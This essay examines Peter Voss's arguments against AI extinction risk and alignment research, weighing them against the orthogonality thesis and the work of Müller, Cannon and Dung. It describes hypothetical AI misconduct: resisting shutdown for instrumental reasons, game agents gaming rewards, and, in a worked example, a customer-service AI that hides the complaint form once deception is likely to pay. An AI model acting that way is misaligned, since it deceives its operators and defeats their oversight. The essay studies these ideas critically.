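# Peter Voss's case against AI alignment research and existential-risk arguments

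## Who is Peter Voss, and which AI risks does he dismiss?

Peter Voss is an engineer and entrepreneur who has been trying since 2001 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a name he helped choose for a machine that can learn and do cognitive work as broadly as a human can. He has long criticized the idea that AGI could wipe out humanity. He also criticizes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, or what is good for people. Voss thinks AGI is close, unlike some other critics of the extinction idea, who think it is distant or impossible. He wants to build it himself and expects people to be safer once it exists.

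### From business software to thinking machines

Voss started in electronics. In 1979, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, he founded his first company, which built microprocessor controls for industrial customers in South Africa. Three years later he started a computer systems business, whose main success was an accounting and planning package for medium-sized firms. The business went public in 1987 with a staff of about 400. He sold his interest in 1992, or in 1993 according to Danaylov (2014), who interviewed him for *There is nothing more important and exciting than building AGI*. The published biographies also differ by a year on some other dates.

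Business software frustrated Voss because it would give an error message or crash whenever a programmer had failed to anticipate something, he recalled in Boom Room's 2026 interview *The Man Who Named AGI Says We're Doing AI Wrong*. So he took five years off to study intelligence: theory of knowledge, free will, consciousness, how children learn, and what IQ tests measure. This included practical work in South Africa, where he computerised a test of cognitive ability designed to avoid bias towards people with Western backgrounds. On the chipmaker Intel's podcast, he said he learned from the project that metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking, predicts general intelligence better than anything else.

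Voss founded his first AI company, Adaptive A.I., in 2001. In 2008 he launched SmartAction to sell that company's technology to call centres. He says his investors did not share his interest in human-level AI, and he left to start again. He founded AGI Innovations in 2013 and Aigo in 2017. Aigo's best-known customer was the 1-800-Flowers group, which used to hire about 3,000 temporary staff for the two weeks around Valentine's Day. Voss says that Aigo automated 90% of the group's chat support. The system could not learn the job by reading the manuals, so his staff entered the business rules by hand, at a cost of several hundred thousand dollars.

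Around the start of 2025, Voss put the commercial business on hold to concentrate on AGI. He told Boom Room that he could build AI at the level of a college graduate in about 18 months if he raised the money for a larger team. In 2023, he had estimated that human-level AI was less than ten years away, possibly five.

Voss calls his approach cognitive AI, meaning systems that engineers design from a theory of cognition and that learn concepts continually from little data. He contrasts it with the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and the basis of today's leading AI systems. He thinks LLMs cannot become AGI because they cannot update themselves with new information after training. So when Voss calls AGI safe, he means a kind of machine that nobody has yet built, not ChatGPT or its successors.

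### Who named AGI

Around 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on how to build machines with broad human-level abilities. By then most of the field had turned to narrow AI, software for one kind of problem. Voss's favourite example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion but could not play checkers. The editors thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative.

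Voss says that he, Goertzel and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, chose the replacement term, "artificial general intelligence". Voss liked the word "general" because psychologists use the letter *g* for the general intelligence that IQ tests are meant to capture. He told this story in a February 2017 essay, "What is AGI", which *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) summarises. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel instead recalls emailing friends for suggestions and getting the term from Legg, and Voss does not appear in the story. On another occasion Goertzel was less sure and credited either Legg or Voss. Goertzel says the book came out in 2005, while IBM gives the year as 2007.

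Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase before any of the three, in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Goertzel learned of the paper only some years after choosing his title. Voss helped to choose the term for the book from which it spread, but several of his biographies overstate his role by saying he "coined" it.

Gubrud feared that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing, while still under their owners' control, would let a state automate arms production completely and multiply its arsenal within days. Rivals of roughly equal strength would then have strong reasons to build up early and strike first.

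### The argument that Voss rejects

Most people who call AGI an existential risk have a different scenario in mind, in which the machine does not do what its owners want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Futurists had speculated about this scenario for decades. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* dates the start of more rigorous work to the 2000s, when researchers began to use decision theory to reason about AI systems. Voss founded his first AI company at about the same time. The standard argument runs roughly as follows.

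1. People will build AGI, and from it will come superintelligence, a machine far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This could happen quickly, since AI systems would take over the job of improving AI.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine need not care about people.
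3. Nobody knows how to give such a machine exactly the goals its makers want. Its actual goals will probably differ from theirs, perhaps in ways that testing does not reveal.
4. Very different final goals give an agent similar reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach when switched off. This is instrumental convergence.
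5. A superintelligence with such goals and such reasons would come into conflict with people and would win.

The machine at the end of the list harms people because they are in the way of something else. The list does not include hatred, anger or ambition.

Voss enthusiastically accepts the first step. He mainly disputes the second and the fourth, because he holds that greater intelligence in practice brings better judgement, and that an urge to survive and dominate comes from biological evolution, which no AI has gone through. If he is right on both counts, the conflict in the fifth step has no obvious cause. On the third, he attributes misaligned behaviour to systems that are badly designed and not smart enough. Voss has long said openly that a better-performing AI will also be a safer one. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this assumption as "unspoken"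 and cite the orthogonality thesis against it.

### What he has said, from 2001 to 2026

Voss's dispute with the AI safety field is almost as old as the field. In June 2001 the Singularity Institute, the research group of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, released *Creating Friendly AI*, a near-book-length background to its guidelines for building benevolent machines. Voss wrote a commentary on the guidelines. The Lifeboat Foundation's list of his writings gives its title with quotation marks around "Friendly", and also links to a piece called "Improved Intelligence Yields Improved Morality". Yudkowsky held that nobody should try to build a mind without a way to ensure that it would choose its values well, and people in that debate counted Voss and Goertzel among his opponents. Voss's relations with Yudkowsky and the institute cannot have been too bad, since he gave an interview for the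 institute's own series and appeared with Yudkowsky at a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons".

The two conversations with Danaylov, published on 4 April and 4 May 2014, covered the same subjects. The first, headlined "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!", discussed the motivation of an AGI, Friendly AI, and *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's 2013 book about the dangers of AI. Danaylov then invited Voss back for a more detailed discussion, which included whether higher intelligence can make us moral. Voss later published essays on AGI, machine consciousness and ethics on the blogging site Medium. He also published *AI Safety Research: A Road to Nowhere* there, which attacks the alignment field directly.

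After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Voss began criticizing LLMs. In The Virtual CISO Podcast (2023), a show about information security, he spent much of the hour on their faults and argued that most of these come from too little intelligence. In the interview that Intel (2024) released in March, he said that more intelligence would make the technology safer and that he was "not really that concerned" about direct risk from AI. He discussed AGI and human flourishing again in June 2025 at a public talk, MPCR Lab's *Principles of AGI with Peter Voss*. A year later he told Boom Room that the fear of an AI "that'll kill us all" was "nonsense", adding that he was not being dismissive and had written about the question at length.

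Voss's core position has hardly changed in 25 years, but his tone has hardened. In 2023 he complained of an "AI risk industry" with hundreds of millions of dollars in funding. By 2026 he guessed the figure was multiple billions, and he said that the "doomers" had brainwashed well-meaning young people.

Voss also qualified his position more clearly in 2026. In 2023 he had relied on the machine's purpose, arguing that a million copies of an AI cancer researcher would have no reason to take over the world. In 2026 he still held that an AGI would have no drives of its own, but he said that much depends on who brings it to market, and that its developers must train it to have values centred on human flourishing. Training an AGI to have such values is alignment, even if he does not call it that.

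### Mundane risks and extinction

Voss's clearest statement of which risks he takes seriously comes from the 2023 podcast. The host, John Verry, asked him about the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that lists properties organisations should look for in an AI system, such as safety, security, explainability, privacy and fairness. Voss thought it was a useful checklist but far too bureaucratic to follow in detail. His larger complaint was that the public debate had "all been lumped together", with no separation between risks of different sizes. Some people mean that everyone will die, while others mean that a group is poorly represented in the data or that misinformation will spread. They talk past each other, he said, and the NIST framework does not cover extinction at all.

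Voss does not deny the smaller risks, but he calls them mundane, meaning familiar from other technology or from ordinary human dishonesty. When Verry asked how people should manage risk, Voss himself brought up misinformation. He said that chatbots and automatic video generation would "absolutely" speed up its spread and that defences had to improve. He suggested that people should generally have to prove who they are online, so that existing laws on libel, hacking and false advertising can be enforced against them, though he conceded that this would hurt whistleblowers. When Verry raised the lawyer who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up, Voss blamed the lawyer, who had chosen the tool and should answer for it. He also said that a company that advertises such a system as reliable for medical advice should expect a lawsuit. He has less patience with complaints of bias, a word he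 thinks people often use to attack real patterns.

Explainability was the only item on the NIST list that struck Voss as new. The companies selling LLMs admit that they cannot say how a model arrives at a given answer, which he found "pretty wild" for a multi-billion-dollar business. He granted that a system with a lot of autonomy and little intelligence could do damage, but he was reassured that such programs are brittle and tend to get stuck or crash before they can do anything very harmful. He was describing the software of 2023, and his point is less reassuring the more reliably such systems work.

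Voss accepted more dangers in later interviews. He predicted to Intel that abundance itself would cause large social disruption, and compared this to the trouble some lottery winners have coping with their money. By 2026 he expected AGI to automate most of today's jobs over time. He thought some kind of income for everyone would have to follow, but asked not to be quoted as a supporter of universal basic income. He accused the large AI companies of building products that addict users and make them less able to run their own lives. When the hosts brought up violent crimes and suicides linked to chatbots, he replied that the models predict words, aim to be agreeable and do not know what they are doing.

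Voss distinguishes these risks from the one he rejects outright, an AGI that turns on humanity. The distinction is sensible, because fraud and extinction call for different evidence and different remedies. But Gubrud's worry fits neither category. A government or company could do catastrophic harm with an obedient AGI, and that harm would hardly be mundane. In these interviews, Voss comes closest to this worry in his remark about who brings AGI to market, but there he is thinking more of companies that want to win at all costs than of armies.

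Voss also argued in 2023 that the extinction argument spread because thousands of people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, now earn a living from AI risk, while nobody gets paid to criticise their work. Voss had a financial incentive too, though neither side's incentives show whether the argument is sound. He was looking for investors when he spoke to Boom Room, and he described AGI as a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity.

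Goertzel and Legg, who share credit with Voss for the term AGI, disagree about its risks. Goertzel's view is close to Voss's. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a 2010 post, he distinguished the modest claim that AGI is a potential existential risk from the much stronger claim that an AGI without a provably friendly design would very probably end in disaster. He could find no clear written argument for the stronger claim, so he pieced one together himself and was not persuaded by it. He still held this view in 2025, when he answered Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the essay *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. Legg, by contrast, named AI as his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview, ahead of an engineered pathogen. In May 2023, as chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, he signed the Center for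 AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

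## Why does he think research on aligning superintelligence is misguided?

In spring 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI models. Voss opposed the pause in Agiledrop's podcast episode *Artificial General Intelligence* (2023). He said that OpenAI's competitors wanted time to catch up, that nobody could police a ban on software, and that a delay would deprive people of the benefits of AI. He also thought a pause would do nothing for safety, because the AI safety community had made "zero progress" in 20 years of work on alignment, lately with hundreds of millions of dollars, and six more months would hardly change that. In any case, he considered alignment "a non-problem".

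Voss did not explain that last remark on the show. His essay *AI Safety Research: A Road to Nowhere* deals with the subject, but this account rests on his interviews and a 2005 lecture. In them he makes three independent claims, some more fully explained than others. He thinks that people who theorise about AGI without building it reach the wrong conclusions about its dangers. He thinks developers will give AGI helpful motives anyway, because people want machines that do things for them. And he thinks that an AGI that kills everyone, on purpose or as a side effect, is not a realistic prospect.

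Voss's charge that alignment research has made no progress does not establish any of these claims, because a problem can go unsolved for 20 years whether it is hard or imaginary. Voss pointed out that Yudkowsky admits the field has made almost no progress, but Yudkowsky concludes from this that people should stop building AGI.

Voss's own field has a similar record. In December 2005 he spoke at the colloquium on transhuman persons, and the organisers' journal printed the lecture as *Implications of Adaptive Artificial General Intelligence, for Legal Rights and Obligations* (2006). He told the audience to look for AGI "in three to six years", or by 2011 at the latest. When it did not come, Voss blamed wrong methods and a lack of support rather than deciding that AGI was a non-problem, and alignment researchers can fairly offer the same excuse.

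### The quarrel over Friendly AI

The argument about when to start safety work goes back to the Singularity Institute's 2001 guidelines, on which Voss wrote his commentary. KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The Singularity Institute wanted builders to include certain design features before their systems were powerful enough to need them, so that later versions would be compatible with the safety measures.

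Part of the reason was a worry about computing power. According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, making an AI friendly depends on architecture and depth of understanding, whereas programmers with less understanding might build AI by brute force. Faster computers would then make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. This worry has held up well. Voss criticized the makers of LLMs, telling Intel that they had tried to "brute force" intelligence with trillions of pieces of information.

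The other reason was how quickly an AI might become more intelligent. Before the institute's text came out, Yudkowsky reported in a mailing-list message that Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, while still working within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely or, failing that, to get him to "overdesign" for one. This fallback does not require anyone to believe in a rapid rise. Early safety work wastes some effort if the rise is slow, but if the rise is fast and nobody has done the work, there may be no chance to do it later.

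Two years later, people on the list were still arguing. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published a *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), which mainly objected that the institute ignored politics. Durant Schoon, who sided with Yudkowsky, replied to Hibbard and mentioned in passing that Voss and Goertzel held opposing views. In a footnote, Schoon (2003) added that this might be the list's familiar disagreement about "when" to work on Friendliness, not "if". He thought the answer depended on how cautious one wanted to be and how seriously one took the possibility of a danger arising too quickly for people to correct.

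Schoon's test is a fair one, and it makes Voss's position in the 2005 lecture hard to understand. Some people expected an AGI to improve itself past all human control within 24 hours of becoming able to learn on its own, and others expected this to take decades. Voss predicted a "firm take-off" of "months rather than years", which would be too fast for the legal system or society to adapt to and impossible to prevent by legislation. Anyone who believes this and also expects AGI within six years has very little time to see the finished design first and study its safety afterwards. By Schoon's test, Voss should have wanted to start studying safety at once.

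Voss said that a core group of advisers at his company was trying to think ahead and guide the technology. But he saw no need for anything like the institute's programme, because he did not expect an AGI to have an agenda of its own. His argument about timing therefore also depended on the machine's motives turning out well without special effort.

By 2023 he was describing a slower process. He told Agiledrop that it was "impossible" for an AGI to become smart enough, overnight or very quickly, to outfox everybody's defences. He argued that anyone who has worked in software knows a complex project can go wrong in a million ways, and that it usually fails to do what its makers expected. A gradual rise is a better basis for waiting, since it leaves time for corrections. He did not say how his view of the speed had changed since 2005, or whether he would also rule out a rise over a few months.

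### Designing Facebook before the Internet

Other people have made a stronger case for waiting than Voss has. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, wanted researchers to develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it behaved in ways its makers didn't expect. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that this was like trying to design Facebook before anyone had used the Internet or even built a computer. Tallinn granted the comparison but said he was not treating AGI as an ordinary technological challenge.

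The institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had an answer. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, compared AGI to autopilot software in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Engineers who need guarantees about how a system will behave choose a very different architecture from engineers who just want it to work with little design effort. If that holds for AGI, a team that waits for a working design before studying alignment will already have chosen the wrong architecture.

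But the institute also had a particular design in mind. According to *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, the institute hoped for a theory that would include a consistent account of how an agent should make decisions, even about itself, and a formal description of human values. The theory would also describe how to build the machine as "a theoretically perfect intelligence". People at the institute expected the theory to give them a decisive advantage in building AGI, because safety added afterwards could not work.

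None of today's leading AI systems is built on such a theory. Companies trained large neural networks instead, and safety researchers had to start again with those. Karnofsky was right about this, and so is Voss when he complains about theorists, but the complaint applies to only one research programme. More general ideas from the same period, such as the warning about brute force, still apply to the new technology, and someone had to develop them before the systems arrived.

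Goertzel, usually Voss's ally, took a position in between. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) thought that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI. They proposed ways to improve the odds in advance, as an alternative to either throttling development or plunging ahead recklessly. Someone building AGI can hold that view without accepting Yudkowsky's theory or his pessimism.

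### Will the market supply the motives?

Voss's main reason for not worrying is that people build AI systems to be useful. On his second Agiledrop podcast, *What's missing in today's artificial intelligence*, he said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that systems designed specifically to help humans would want to take over the world. He called helping their "inherent design and motivation". In 2005 he had similarly argued that an AGI would have no agenda of its own "unless you specifically design it to do so", and that there is little reason to want that, since "we want them to do things for us." On Digitally Curious' *Navigating the World of Artificial General Intelligence with Peter Voss from Aigo.ai*, the host asked whether machines might overrule people. Voss replied that the designers will decide where humans keep the final say.

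All of this assumes that designers can give a machine the motives they intend. Alignment researchers study whether and how that can be done. If Voss expects AGI to be safe because its developers will have made it want to help, he expects alignment to succeed, and he cannot also call it a non-problem because the machine will be helpful.

He could answer that this is ordinary engineering and needs no separate field, just as making a car go where the driver steers is part of designing the car. That answer works for machines whose behaviour engineers specify in detail, such as the flower-shop chatbot for which Voss's staff typed in the business rules, but less well for a machine that learns most of what it knows. Voss requires an AGI to form new concepts by itself, and he told Agiledrop that these concepts "can't just be force fed".

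Such a machine would also form its own concept of what it means to help someone. If complex software can go wrong in a million ways, as Voss says, so can the part meant to make the machine helpful.

Hibbard and Schoon had already argued about an example in 2003. Hibbard wanted to start an AI with simple measures of human happiness and have it develop them as it learned, much as a baby's love for its mother grows out of warmth and milk. Schoon asked why they would develop in the right way. A machine that followed such a rule literally, without understanding the reason for it, might fill everyone with tiny devices that keep them blissful. Its makers would have designed it to help people, and it would be doing what they had specified.

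Customers are not a reliable check on this either. They can reject a product that visibly fails, but not one whose faults appear only in rare or unfamiliar situations. They also buy things that are bad for them. Voss himself told Agiledrop that pharmaceutical companies advertise drugs that do not work and cause harm, and he has accused AI companies of building addictive products.

Moreover, some customers want weapons. In 2005 Voss said it would make a big difference whether his company or the military built the first AGI, since a machine whose whole purpose was to kill the enemy would presumably have a different psychology. He worried much more about AGI in the wrong human hands than about an AGI with a mind of its own. This ranking makes sense for someone who trusts designers to get the motives they want, but it also means that commercial demand protects people only while the paying customers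 have benign aims.

### How would anyone know?

Voss told Agiledrop that deciding when to trust an AGI would not be very different from deciding when to trust a new employee or supplier. You start with a small project, see how it goes, and build up confidence. AIs can also check one another's work, which should make quality control easier than with people.

Companies introduce most new technology this way, and it would catch many faults. But it relies on behaviour in small projects to predict behaviour in large ones. An employee who handles petty cash honestly may not be trustworthy with all of the company's money, and an AGI's situation could change far more than an employee's.

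His claim that catastrophe is unrealistic has the same weakness. An AGI would be unlikely to defeat all human defences overnight, but the machines Voss envisages would not need to. He would follow his million AI cancer researchers with more machines to work on batteries, nanotechnology, poverty and even governance, and people would already have handed them much of this work because of their good record. Whether they would have any reason to misuse that position depends on their goals, which Voss's point about speed does not address.

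He also told Agiledrop that the fear comes mainly from people with "just a theoretical approach", who have reasoned themselves into a position they can't get out of. Legg is an awkward counterexample, since he co-founded DeepMind and still signed the statement on extinction.

### Research on the models that exist

Alignment researchers no longer have to work on imaginary machines, because AI companies can study the behaviour of the models they already have. Shapira, a critic of this work, writes in *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* that it assumes researchers who know in detail how a model behaves under different conditions can work out what problems to expect from more powerful ones.

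Voss's argument from the market depends on whether a model's good behaviour in the situations it was trained on carries over to others, which such work could test. Suppose a company responds to complaints by training its model on the cases customers complained about. The complaints may then stop while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same. Small trial projects would not reveal this if they resembled the training cases.

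In 2003, Schoon proposed a remedy for this kind of failure, an AI that understands the reasons for its values and so can work them out again when its circumstances change. Hibbard disagreed. He thought builders should control the AI's values and, when it came to its reasoning, ensure only that it was accurate. Neither had a system to test this on. With a working model, researchers could train one copy on examples of good behaviour and another on the reasons behind them, then see which does better in a situation new to both. That would not settle the matter for a machine that redesigns itself, which is what Schoon had in mind. Still, both sides of the old quarrel about timing have a point, because the idea was developed before there was a working model but can only be tested with one.

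Voss's complaint that the field theorises about systems nobody has built does not apply to research on existing models. Whether that research also rebuts his charge of zero progress depends on how much of it carries over to stronger machines. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a machine far more capable than its testers. Voss can add that LLMs are the wrong kind of system, so lessons from them may not hold for the AGI he has in mind. He may be right, but his own confidence is open to the same doubt, because it rests partly on his experience with systems that are not AGI either.

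People who expect the worst from superintelligence make a similar complaint about this research. Shapira compares studying current models' behaviour to psychoanalysis and says it will "crumble into dust when superintelligence arrives". He and Voss both doubt that present research will make a superintelligence safe, but Voss thinks nobody needs research to do that, while Shapira thinks it is needed and nobody is close to a method that would work.

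## Does greater intelligence make a machine safer and more moral?

Voss sees no need for research on aligning a superintelligence, largely because he expects intelligence itself to make it safe and moral. He argues that a machine will cause fewer accidents as it understands more, and behave better as it reasons better. Experience with ordinary software supports the claim about accidents. The claim that intelligence alone produces good behaviour is harder to defend, and his argument that AI won't cause extinction depends on it, because a superintelligence that wiped out humanity in pursuit of its goals would not be doing so by accident.

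### Accidents of stupid machines

On The Virtual CISO Podcast, Voss gave the example of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which had listened in on a private conversation a few years earlier. He said the real problem was that Alexa "wasn't smart enough". A smarter assistant would have known whether the conversation was relevant to it. He said much the same about self-driving cars, which cannot respond properly to situations that were missing from their training and that no programmer thought of. There are a great many such situations, and Voss thinks handling them takes reasoning and the ability to learn on the spot.

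Voss is right about a large class of failures. If a car brakes for a shadow, a better understanding of shadows would solve the problem, because nobody's goals were at fault. Alexa is a less convincing example, because what counts as relevant depends on what the assistant is for. A couple's private conversation is irrelevant to an assistant built only to answer requests, but very relevant to one built to find out what people might buy. Greater intelligence would make that second assistant better at eavesdropping.

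Voss also argues that weak programs are brittle and tend to crash before they can do much damage. He said an autonomous system with real adaptive intelligence will be safer because it can think about its actions and consider "a much wider context".

In Voss's account, weak systems are safe because they fail, and strong systems are safe because they understand. But a program could be reliable enough to finish what it starts and still lack the judgement to stop when it should. Voss's argument doesn't rule out this danger unless judgement always improves at least as fast as competence.

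### From better reasoning to better ethics

The podcast's host, John Verry, asked what would prevent a human-level AI from becoming evil. Voss answered by pointing to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. He said emotion drove people to hit back at somebody, and they acted on poor information about weapons of mass destruction without thinking through whether their actions would bring the results they wanted. He called rational thinking "an evolutionary afterthought" in humans. He argued that an AI would not have the survival and reproductive drives behind such emotions, because nobody has a reason to build them in. He told Intel that an AI will be able to think much more rationally than people, though its developers must teach it to think critically and avoid logical fallacies.

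Voss has long held this view. In his 2005 lecture, he said that he had once spent quite a bit of time on whether a moral system could be based on rationality, and that virtues such as honesty and integrity are "just a by-product of rationality". In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, an undated note for the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, he accused Hall of ruling out a rationally derived morality, condemning self-interest, and missing the importance of high-level intelligence and consciousness to morality. Rational ethics came up again in his second conversation with Danaylov in 2014.

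Voss found an AGI that is purely a tool much more frightening than one with a mind of its own. He argued in the lecture that a tool is only as moral as the person using it, whereas an AGI with its own mind "may well be benign, rational, and moral". He also hoped that AGI advisers would improve their owners, for instance by asking someone who was about to lose their temper whether that was a smart thing to do. But he wondered whether AGIs would be "moral amplifiers", which make bad people worse and good people better. He admitted that he had not explored this idea much.

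"Amplifier" is a good description of what reasoning does to an aim. Voss told Verry that he would rather call bad conduct "counterproductive" than immoral, but avoiding counterproductive acts makes an agent good only if its aim is good. In the lecture, Voss said that everyone ultimately wants people to be happy and live good lives. If everyone does share that aim, better reasoning will serve it, and a disastrous war is a mistake even by the standards of those who start it. But the men who planned the 2001 attacks also reasoned carefully, and their aim was to kill many people, so more foresight would have made them deadlier.

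Similarly, a rational person who depends on other people's trust has a selfish reason to be honest, but a machine that no longer needed their trust would lose that reason, and Voss expects an AGI to have little self-interest anyway. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well: it might gain from doing so, have a lasting benevolent disposition, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each is either insufficient or unlikely to come about unless developers deliberately design for it.

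### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Much of this dispute comes from different meanings of "intelligence". *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which argues for the orthogonality thesis, uses the word to mean roughly skill at finding the means to a given goal. The thesis is hard to deny on that meaning, since such skill puts almost no limit on what the goal is. Voss means a broader rationality that also judges whether a goal makes sense.

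The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the extinction argument is invalid because it relies on two different meanings of "intelligence". Its prediction that machines will escape human control assumes something like human intelligence, only greater, while its claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal assumes a device that never questions its goal.

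Müller and Cannon point out that a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing, and stop. They see no reason why a mind far above the human level could not do the same. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them as a result, and act on the change. Someone who disagrees with Müller and Cannon has to say that such a mind could not or would not take at least one of these steps.

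Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only the narrower skill could be an existential risk, because a superhuman chess program has no information about the world beyond its board. This reason is weaker now than it was in 2021, because companies have since trained single models to write software, prove theorems and operate other programs, without first having to make them wise about goals. A machine that was good enough at reaching goals in the real world could be dangerous whatever we called its ability. Müller and Cannon are right that a powerful AI might be able to question its goals, but it would not necessarily be motivated to change them.

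### Fixing the faults or hiding the form

More skill can change an AI system's behaviour while its goal stays the same. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of customer service and scores it by the percentage fall in complaints. The system can fix the faults that customers complain about, which is certain to cut complaints by 60%. It can also hide the complaint form, which cuts complaints by 95% if nobody notices and by nothing if somebody does.

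If the system picks the option with the higher expected score, its choice depends on its chance of getting away with hiding the form. At a 50% chance, hiding has an expected score of 0.5 × 95 = 47.5, which is below the 60 for fixing the faults, so the system fixes them. At 90%, hiding has an expected score of 85.5, so the system hides the form. Hiding becomes the higher-scoring option when the chance exceeds 60/95, or about 63%.

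The less skilful system looks honest and would pass a trial only because it is bad at deception. A penalty for getting caught would help, but it has to grow quickly as detection becomes rarer. To make fixing the faults the better choice, the penalty must exceed 255 points if deception has a 90% chance of succeeding, and 3,405 points if it has a 99% chance.

Intelligence could also make the system better at fixing faults, which supports Voss's view. If it could honestly cut complaints by 90%, hiding the complaint form would be the better option only if the chance of success were above about 95%. Whether the system improves faster at fixing faults or at hiding them depends on the task and how closely people are watching.

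Voss would probably reply that an intelligent system knows what the company meant. In the lecture, as printed in *The Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness* (2006), he gave the example of a rule never to hurt another person. People understand that the rule assumes nobody is attacking them, and they use their intelligence to work out the exception. Such a system would likewise understand that the company wants fewer dissatisfied customers, and that a missing form does not make customers more satisfied.

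This is a good reply to the fear that a superintelligence will take its instructions too literally because it does not understand them. But the system in the example understands them well, and it tries to avoid notice because it knows the company would object. Knowing what the company wants does not make the system pursue it, and its score rewards only the fall in complaints. Voss could add that a competent designer would choose a better score, but then the safety would come from the designer's choice of goal rather than from the system's intelligence.

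### Could it know what is right and not care?

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes the same distinction in general terms in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024). Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at working out what it morally ought to do, but it still might not be motivated to act on its conclusions. In Bostrom's standard example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. If it changed its goal, it would probably make fewer paperclips, so in most situations its present goal gives it no reason to change. In a shorter summary, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants their team to win. If the player's goal changed, they might join the opposing side, which would be bad for the team.

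As Müller and Cannon stress, however, people do change their deepest goals. Dung replies that people do not give up basic drives such as the need to eat or breathe, and that an AI's final goals might be more like those. AI systems may also get their goals differently from people. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its developers define, and developers can train systems to maximise almost any reward very well. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as its makers intended.

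Dung partly acknowledges the limits of this evidence. It depends on treating patterns in a system's behaviour as its goals, but a program that circles for points may not have a goal in any richer sense. Nobody knows whether every kind of reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence needs. If only some could, intelligence would put some limits on a system's goals.

Voss could make more of that possibility than he has. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, a machine that learned enough to become superintelligent would probably also acquire some moral sensitivity. This would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible, but Voss only needs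 the machines that people actually build to be good. Dung answers that moral ability is not the same as moral motivation. His answer leaves open that the two might develop together in practice, but so far the evidence for Railton's suggestion comes from humans.

Voss's view also has some weaker historical support. Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence helped them see what was wrong. But many scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they hardly needed unusual moral insight to oppose the regime.

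The most ambitious argument for Voss's side, which Dung takes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, comes from moral philosophy. Suppose that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that a mind can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). A superintelligence would then discover what is right and be motivated to do it.

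These are respectable views. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of them would hold both. The real figure is probably lower because, in Dung's view, moral realists are more likely to reject internalism.

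Dung's main objection is that internalism concerns what counts as a moral judgement. Imagine a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists accept that such a person can exist, but say that the professor does not sincerely judge anything to be wrong, or lacks the relevant concepts. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which would not have protected anyone. Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are, say, psychologically normal, and that other motives can override this motivation.

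Dung's argument defeats the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals, but it does not show that bad goals are likely, or how hard it would be to give a superintelligence good goals on purpose.

### Why the idea appeals to people

Many people share Voss's intuition. Myers and Everett tested whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, participants read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, and they gave higher moral ratings when the description said that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI extremely intelligent. In another, the description said that a breakthrough had suddenly made Tom or OmegaAI much more intelligent, which raised moral ratings more for OmegaAI than for Tom.

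Because the word "intelligence" is ambiguous, researchers in later studies told participants to think only of the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards. Participants still expected greater intelligence to bring more moral knowledge. They also expected it to bring more motivation to avoid harm, help others and be fair, which does not follow from that definition.

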